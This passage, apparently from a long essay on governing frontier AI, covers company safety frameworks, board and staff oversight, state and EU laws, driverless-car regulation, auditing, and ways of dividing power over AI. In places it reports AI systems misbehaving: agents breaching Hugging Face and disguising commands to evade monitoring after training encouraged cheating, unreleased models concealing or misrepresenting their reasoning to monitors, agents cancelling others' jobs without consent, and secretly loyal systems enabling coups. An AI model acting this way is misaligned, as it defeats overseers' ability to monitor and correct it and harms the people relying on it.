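Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, reasoning that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Some revision is healthy, because the first versions were guesses about technology that nobody had built yet. But a company may publish much the same text whether it is learning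 from experience or giving in to pressure. People could tell which more easily if someone with no stake in the company had to approve any change that weakened a safeguard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is harder to abandon because it explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. The company's older framework still covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

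The people who apply a framework can also lose their positions. In May 2024, weeks after OpenAI dismantled a team devoted to long-term safety, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new safety committee that he would lead (Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left the committee that September, and it became a body of independent directors. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts three safety structures that OpenAI has taken apart, the latest in August 2026. The article cautions that the timing doesn't prove a connection with the Hugging Face breach. Spreading safety staff across product teams can make sense, since they may notice problems earlier, but they then report to managers with deadlines, and no single unit has the job of objecting.

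A company's board can in principle overrule its managers. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit then controlled the company, and its directors had full legal authority to dismiss him and owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees, many with valuable shares to sell, threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Fortune (2024) describes the three directors who lost their seats as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that his concerns about the company's changing culture had begun before these events.

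It is still disputed whether the dismissal was a correction or a mistake. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The old board had also explained its decision badly. Either way, it had the authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't enforce the decision, because the company's value lay in people who could leave.

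Public officials have since strengthened the position of OpenAI's overseers. In 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October, on conditions. The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. This arrangement is better than the 2023 one because two officials whom Altman can't dismiss have an interest in enforcing it, although staff can still leave.

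When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees held no financial stake in the company and were to gain the right to choose most of its directors. This arrangement protects the company's mission from ordinary disputes with investors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

### Staff who object

Employees see the models first, so the reporting step depends on them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people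 who report crimes, and that much of what worried them was legal.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard such disputes are to judge from outside. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

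Both accounts may contain some truth. A frontier developer has secrets that would help rivals or criminals, and it needs rules about who may share them. But OpenAI investigated the conduct, judged it and imposed the penalty, and it has not said publicly exactly what the three did. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who saw this will think harder before they talk to an outside evaluator. An independent arbitrator with access to the messages could settle whether the rule was reasonable and whether anyone broke it, without publishing the secrets.

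Others left by choice. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

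Someone who believes that a company's work endangers the world has a good reason to leave, because staying helps that work along and gives the company a reputation for caution. Outsiders also learn something from a public resignation that they couldn't have learned otherwise, and Coxon's drew a lot of attention to the subject.

Safety staff have a reason to stay at AI companies because outsiders can't see the most dangerous models. Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, meaning objection from within. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 would object to an unsafe release. If 30 of those 40 resign, objectors fall from 40% of the staff to 14% (10 of 70), and the company can fill the vacancies with people who are comfortable with its plans. But staying to object works only if objectors keep their jobs, which the October dismissals make less certain.

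Staff have the most power while they are threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's employees showed when they brought Altman back. An employee who resigns alone uses up their leverage. Safety researchers might achieve more by agreeing in advance on what would make them all leave than by resigning separately, although their colleagues could replace them more easily than OpenAI could have replaced nearly everyone. Those who leave can still be useful if they join an outside evaluator or a government office that has access to the models.

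*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to them, the models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some had concealed their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

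OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the unreleased models are hard to control. The sources are anonymous and nobody can tell how representative they are, but they are the people best placed to know.

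Some of those involved want companies to keep their strongest models internal. Anthropic rightly answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that had never been released. If models stayed internal, companies would also get no complaints from customers, who found the flattery in GPT-4o, and would have to rely on employees to notice faults.

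### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary EU code of practice explains how companies can comply.

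| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Disclosure | Published framework; a report with each new model | Published framework | Documents for regulators; some published summaries |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
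| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks | Relies on general labour law | General EU whistleblower rules |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Outside evaluation in most cases under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's law resembles the other two state laws, but it is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

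The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $900 million, while California's would be $1 million, which the company takes in every 18 minutes. A small fine can still matter if it comes with bad publicity or a lawsuit, but the amount alone won't give a company a financial reason to delay a product worth billions.

The Hugging Face breach shows how far these laws reach. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the breach caused neither. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' disguised commands might qualify, but that is open to dispute. In Europe, Constantin points out, the reporting rules may not cover the model that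 did most of the work in the breach, because the EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. California does better here because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though those summaries are not public.

A shorter deadline would not have helped either, because the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI took about seven weeks from the first sighting of a message board to understand what its agents had done. It then told the public within days, sooner than California's deadline required. To shorten those seven weeks, a law would have to set requirements for monitoring, or require companies to report lesser escapes so that someone else could notice the pattern.

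California's whistleblower protection is useful but narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and keep the people who use it informed. The rules may not protect an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, or a researcher who takes a concern to METR.

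The state laws do least for the last two steps. California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but the company writes that framework and may change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Officials can punish a company for breaking its framework but can't easily challenge the framework as too weak. The European Commission has wider powers over models on the market. State attorneys general can also use older laws. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the breach, and that others asked the company to preserve its documents.

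### The comparison with driverless cars

Regulators have much firmer control over driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, from running driverless cars on freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then went further than California required and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

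All four steps worked quickly here, before anyone was injured. Other drivers and the police can see a car go where it shouldn't. Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, so the state could act without first proving a crime or winning a lawsuit. The state could also limit the remedy to the roads where the fault had appeared.

Waymo gave way readily, but California has also overruled a company that resisted. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise at first denied withholding it. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

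Published data make such decisions easier to defend. Since 2021 the federal government has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* gives Waymo's own estimate that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check this estimate against the public record. It also supports an objection to the ban that California can weigh using the data. If driverless cars are that much safer on freeways too, passengers who switch to human drivers face more danger.

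Nobody has comparable numbers for frontier models. A count of incidents means little without the number of times the models ran, and companies seldom publish either. A better record might contain figures like those from the breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 of them used the main message board during the period the investigators studied. If every frontier developer had to report how many agents it ran and how many broke out of their limits, regulators could at least see whether the rate was rising. The comparison with driverless cars would still be imperfect, because cars have small accidents from which everyone can learn, while a model might have few before a very large one.

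### Investigators, auditors and a testing centre

Casper, an AI researcher, argues that people who want safe AI have focused too much on technical alignment. Casper thinks the people who cause a catastrophe probably won't have been following the best practices of their time, so better practices alone won't prevent it. Casper wants more government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters, and expects this work never to end. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that somebody still has to invent good practices before anyone can follow them, and that most people in the field already worry about institutions. The Hugging Face breach supports both arguments, because OpenAI's training had encouraged the agents to cheat, which is a technical fault, and its staff then let them carry on.

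Watney proposes several such institutions, including an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board for AI, which would reconstruct accidents and near misses. Investigators with legal powers could have examined the whole period from May onwards and interviewed anyone they chose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. To answer the deepest questions, they might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

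This would be expensive, and companies could reasonably worry about leaks. A tiered system could reduce both problems, with a short inquiry into every serious incident and a full one for the few that seem to reveal something new. If an AI board could only recommend changes, like the aviation board it is modeled on, a frontier developer should at least have to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, and a third body should rule on any recommendation the developer refuses.

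Auditors could look for problems before an accident happens. Watney wants a range of independent auditing organisations that can move faster than government and examine models that companies use only internally. But a company may choose auditors who please it. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat ("Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors", 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

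Illinois could copy much of this before its audits begin. The parallel is imperfect because experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again. Few people are qualified to audit models, and many of them used to work for the companies or hope to. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which helps keep it independent, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation and estimates that this was worth about $400,000.

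Watney's cheapest proposal is to properly fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models. He estimates that the office would need about $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan. Super PACs put nearly as much AI-related money into the 2026 congressional races. He blames the delay in funding on inertia and low political interest, not opposition. With more money, the office could give officials their own evidence instead of the companies', though testing alone wouldn't give it the power to act on its findings. Watney also wants Congress to have more expert staff, partly to oversee the government's own use of AI.

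Watney suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission by different methods, as the Pentagon's research agency does with difficult technical problems. That would protect against one testing centre's blind spots and make it harder for a company to win over every examiner. It would also divide a small pool of experts, and the government makes that pool smaller than necessary. Many of the best researchers were born abroad, and Watney notes that the United States has no quick way to give them the security clearances they would need to discuss the most sensitive findings with officials.

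## Dividing power over advanced AI among independent holders

Chartering several testing organisations, as Watney suggests, is one way to distribute power over AI. Power is distributed when several holders share it and each can act, refuse and criticise independently of the others. People use the term for at least four arrangements, which protect against different errors: many developers, many owners or users, several branches that must agree, and many critics who are free to object.

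A country with many developers doesn't depend on one company's judgement. If one company overlooks a promising safety method, another may try it. But any one company can also release a dangerous model without asking the others.

Wide ownership and use of AI protect people from exclusion. Ownership spreads the income, and access gives citizens and small firms tools to defend their interests. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wants any AI that acts for him to be under his own control, not a monopoly's. But shareholders may have no vote, and if a million people use the same model, its faults affect them all.

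If several branches must agree, as when a company needs a regulator's permission and a court can overrule the regulator, no branch can make a rash or selfish decision alone. But requiring agreement also makes useful decisions, including corrections, fail more often.

Critics can examine and object but can't make the decisions. They are good at finding errors and do little damage when they are wrong, but the people in charge can ignore them.

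A country can have one of these arrangements without the others. It could have ten AI companies and jail anyone who criticised them, or it could have a single state laboratory and a free press that scrutinised it.

### When any one developer can act

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, whatever the others do. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%, and with twenty it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. For twenty developers to be as safe together as one, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.26%.

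This problem arises even among people with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want to serve the common good and can each take some step alone. Whoever most overestimates the step's value then decides for everybody. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but almost none did. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

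In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. In a group of four, at least one person does so about half the time. As a group grows, its highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, tends to get further from the truth, even though its average estimate becomes more accurate.

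Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before acting, or demand stronger evidence when many others could also act. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only if they estimate it at 1 or more. People can also hold a majority vote and obey it even if they disagree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments until a conference could agree on guidelines.

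One objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may better remember the dissenters who succeeded than those who did harm, and that a fair vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, objects to the idea that the curse afflicts every group of agents, however rational.

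Ellsberg's example is a strong argument for letting one person raise an alarm. It is a much weaker one for letting one company release a model, because an inquiry can dismiss a false alarm but nobody can recall a model that others have copied.

Developers also influence one another, so their risks aren't independent. Imagine two companies deciding whether to spend three months testing a model before they sell it. If they make the same choice, they split a $100 billion market equally. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and takes $80 billion. Skipping the tests earns a company $30 billion more whatever its rival does, so both skip them. They still split the market equally, but neither company has tested its model. If a regulator made both companies test, neither would lose any sales.

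Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers can tell which products are safer. But customers can't tell this for the rare disasters that matter most, so these benefits don't remove the need for a rule that binds everyone.

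### Reviewers and their shared mistakes

Requiring several reviewers to all approve a release stops more bad releases than relying on one reviewer, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose five reviewers each independently misjudge a release 20% of the time. If all five must approve it, a bad release gets through only when all five err, with probability 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%. But a good release needs five correct judgements, so the rule blocks 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of good releases. Under a majority rule, about 6% of bad releases get through and about 6% of good ones are blocked.

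These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. If their errors are perfectly correlated, five reviewers are no better than one, and every rule gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The table also shows a case in between, where the five share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise.

| Who must approve | Bad releases approved, independent errors | Good releases blocked, independent errors | Bad releases approved, half shared | Good releases blocked, half shared |
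|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% | 44% | 10% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 10% | 44% |

If all five reviewers must approve a release, they are about 300 times as likely to approve a bad one when they share half their judgements as when they judge independently. Unanimity is still the safest rule, but it gives far less protection than you would expect from five signatures.

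The best rule depends on how harmful a bad release is compared with blocking a good one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, unanimity does less expected harm than majority rule when the bad release is more than about 11 times as harmful. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not for a minor update to a spreadsheet assistant.

A veto is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the rest of the world supports. Vetoes are most dangerous when they keep an existing mistake in place. An institution could require all its reviewers to approve a release but let any two of them suspend it, so that a correction wouldn't have to wait for unanimous agreement.

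Reviewers share mistakes when they depend on the same person, data, money or model. Five laboratories may all rely on test results from the developer, need its fees, answer to the same minister, or use the same AI model to read transcripts, and a regulator can't learn this by counting them. It could measure how often reviewers share mistakes by planting known faults in test models and recording who misses which. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults independently, about 4% of the faults should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second reviewer adds very little.

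AI agents make such shared mistakes easily. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same record and chose which resource to request. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 out of eight possible jobs when every agent's instructions also included the same number, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The overall share of requests for the most popular resource barely changed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Google's Gemini improved similarly, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice in every condition. Giving copies of a model different information can therefore make them more independent, but not reliably, so reviewers would do better to use different models as well.

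### The danger of a single controller

If each additional developer raises the chance that someone releases a dangerous system, one answer is to allow only one developer. People who fear concentrated power reply that this would replace the risk of an accident with the risk of a ruler nobody could stop.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse that risk in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). According to the summary in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), they describe three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to an institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that an army or ministry installed it without knowing whom it served. Or a small group could keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. These dangers can combine, since a group with exclusive access to the best models can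 more easily hide what it has trained them to do.

Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, restricting even senior executives' access to models, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup if a plotter would need all their systems, but increases it if any one supplier's systems would be enough. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 20% chance of having systems with a secret loyalty to the plotter. The chance that all three do is 0.2³ = 0.8%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, compared with 20% for a single supplier. An army that divides its contracts should therefore make sure that no supplier's systems could seize power alone and that the others could detect and resist an attempt.

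Forethought argues that a single project to build advanced AI would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would tie the developer more closely to the government. The government could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but the project might ignore them once it had enough power. A monopoly can break a promise to treat its customers well without losing much business, because they have no rival to switch to.

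### One project, several companies or open weights

The main arguments for centralising AI development are that it could reduce racing between developers, keep safety standards high and protect models from theft. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring* mostly warns against a single project, but concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to keep safety standards high. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

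None of these arguments is decisive. One Western project would eliminate racing between Western companies, but China might respond by centralising its own work and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but would attract more serious attacks. A government could also help several companies protect their weights. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That position is reasonable, but it depends on governments regulating the race between companies.

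An international project might combine the advantages of a single developer with some division of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government, and therefore prefers a coalition of democracies working under a temporary agreement. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

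The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%, and other countries and companies could own the rest, though companies would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding member could use kill switches to shut down the data centres.

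The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted weights. A method called Shamir's secret sharing shows how this could work. Suppose the decryption key is 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three countries one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can redraw the line and find that it starts at 7. One country alone learns nothing about the key, because lines with every possible starting value pass through its point. Real systems use larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, and they can require more than two holders to cooperate. This protects a stored model well, but someone has to reassemble the model to run it, and whoever operates the data centre might copy it then.

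The plan is unusually concrete, which makes it easy to criticise. Forethought itself worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. It has also become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

Releasing a model's weights to the public goes furthest in the opposite direction. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and no company can cut off a customer who already has a copy. But users can remove its safeguards. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of using a model to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Schneier on Security observes that governments have mostly waited for harm before reacting because one person could do only limited damage. Open weights suit that approach as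 long as the damage each user can do with the model stays limited, but releasing them is reckless if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

Releasing a model's weights also distributes less power than it seems to. Anyone can download a large model, but only people with many expensive chips can run thousands of copies of it or train its successor. A sensible policy could allow open release of models whose worst misuse would be tolerable, and require independent approval for the rest. Forethought's draft treaty likewise makes releasing weights a major decision.

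### How teams of AI agents divide responsibility

Dividing power usually means dividing work too, which may leave nobody responsible for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each would already bring the average to $1,080. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, teams scored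 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, writing a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. The programmers finished their own parts but were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw it miss patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

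Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. In separate consulting tasks, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also made one model's teams behave better than a single agent.

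*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. In one of its four settings, up to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running Anthropic's Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. In larger teams, many agents never acted. Agents running OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent.

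The remedies varied with the setting. For the computing budget, the group did better with a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, and groups of four or eight then beat the coordinator. In a simulated clinic, clearer rules about booking urgent patients raised the share of successful cases from about 70% to 95% with Opus 5, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

Appointing a leader didn't help in every setting. When personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, the agent that placed the order had often not yet read a message about someone's special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5. Trying again with no other change satisfied the request 46% of the time, compared with 47% when only a leader could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73%. For human institutions, this suggests requiring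 decision-makers to read objections before acting, though a person can open a message without considering it.

Both experiments are good evidence that dividing work has drawbacks and that someone needs to be responsible for the whole, but they are poor evidence for giving one holder all the power. Neither tested a coordinator that favoured one user or concealed its own mistakes, so neither measured the protection that division offers.

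### A company that hides a fault

Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model can evade monitoring, and decides to tell nobody. Rival developers have the expertise to recognise the fault and a commercial reason to expose it, but they can examine only what the company sells. A rival whose own model has the same fault may also prefer to keep quiet. Customers will notice the fault only if it spoils their own work.

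Five official reviewers could all miss the same fault if they relied on the company's own test results, so they would need separate access to the model and its records. Adding independent critics would then raise the chance that at least one finds the fault, just as adding developers raises the chance that at least one causes harm. If each critic has a 20% chance of finding it, five have a 67% chance between them and twenty have a 99% chance. More critics will also raise more false alarms, but the public can tolerate many of these if an alarm leads only to an inquiry.

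Paliskara and colleagues cite a September 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website that spring, which the public hadn't known. Journalists could publicise the incident without any authority over OpenAI, but a duty to report such incidents would have made it public sooner.

Organisations that buy and use AI can provide another check. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* suggests that medical licensing bodies could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, malpractice insurers could charge more to clinicians who ignore professional norms, and purchasers could reject systems that fall short of a professional body's standards. An AI company would then have to satisfy many bodies instead of winning over one regulator. The essay draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found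 the arrangements that lasted usually had several overlapping ways to monitor and enforce the rules, so that one failure didn't bring down the rest.

Cosmos Institute contrasts this with proposals to hand AI to the communities it affects. Those proposals often leave unclear who belongs to a community, and a small organised group can dominate its meetings. One reader of the essay objected that professional bodies have a similar weakness, because taxi drivers might call driverless cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Overlapping bodies also have little influence over a model that a company uses only internally.

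Open weights would let outsiders look for faults in a model, but a company hiding a fault is unlikely to publish the model that has it. An international project would have inspectors from several countries, and one of them might report what the others wanted to conceal. But if all the members had invested in the project and none had a competing one, they would share a reason to keep quiet.

### A government that abuses its power

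If a government uses AI to track its opponents and ignores court orders to stop, having many AI companies offers limited protection, because one law or threat can reach all of them. It still helps if some companies refuse to help and the government can't easily replace them. Courts and legislatures can forbid the abuse, but they need people or systems that will obey them instead of the executive. Governments may also depend less on citizens' cooperation as AI replaces their labour.

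Open weights would let citizens keep tools that the government couldn't withdraw. Dissidents could use them to analyse official documents or to write software that evades censorship. But the government could use the same models with far more computing power, and it would control the police and the data centres.

Under Forethought's draft treaty for an international project, members other than the United States could together cast at most 48% of the votes. Enforcing the treaty requires two-thirds, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. If the United States were the abuser, the other members would have to rely on the kill switches, which would protect them only if the switches still worked after American officials had tried to disable them. Forethought mentions a milder version in which each founding member could destroy only its own chips. That would deprive an abusive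 government of its partners' chips but leave it with those on its own territory.

Foreign suppliers may have more practical leverage. The most advanced chips depend on factories and machines in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Forethought expects these countries to have considerable bargaining power early in a period of rapid AI progress, because new factories take years to build. They could refuse to sell more chips to a government that turned AI against its citizens. But that government would keep the chips it already had, and the suppliers would lose their leverage if it built its own factories.

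## Choosing, limiting and withdrawing power over advanced AI

Somebody has to choose who holds power over advanced AI, however many holders share it. Power is selective if people give it to chosen holders for stated purposes and withdraw it from those who perform badly or exceed those purposes. One can judge any such arrangement partly by asking who chooses the holders, what they may use the power for, and how others can take it back.

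California officials grant Waymo's permit, which covers driverless taxis on certain roads, and they can suspend all or part of it, as they did for freeways in November 2026. It is much less clear who grants, limits or can withdraw a frontier developer's power. Nobody chose OpenAI or Anthropic to decide how capable the world's AI should become. They acquired that power by raising money and training good models, and no one outside the companies has a routine way to take a particular model away from them.

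Popper cared more about removing bad rulers than about choosing good ones. With advanced AI, the choice matters more than he allowed, because a badly chosen holder of power, whether a company, a regulator or an AI system, might do irreversible harm before anyone could remove it.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments find it hard to write detailed rules for AI, because the technology changes faster than legislation and few engineers work for the state. They often leave the details to industry bodies that set technical standards. But a standard for hiring software has to settle how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is a political question. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a way to get technical skill without giving up political control. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate.

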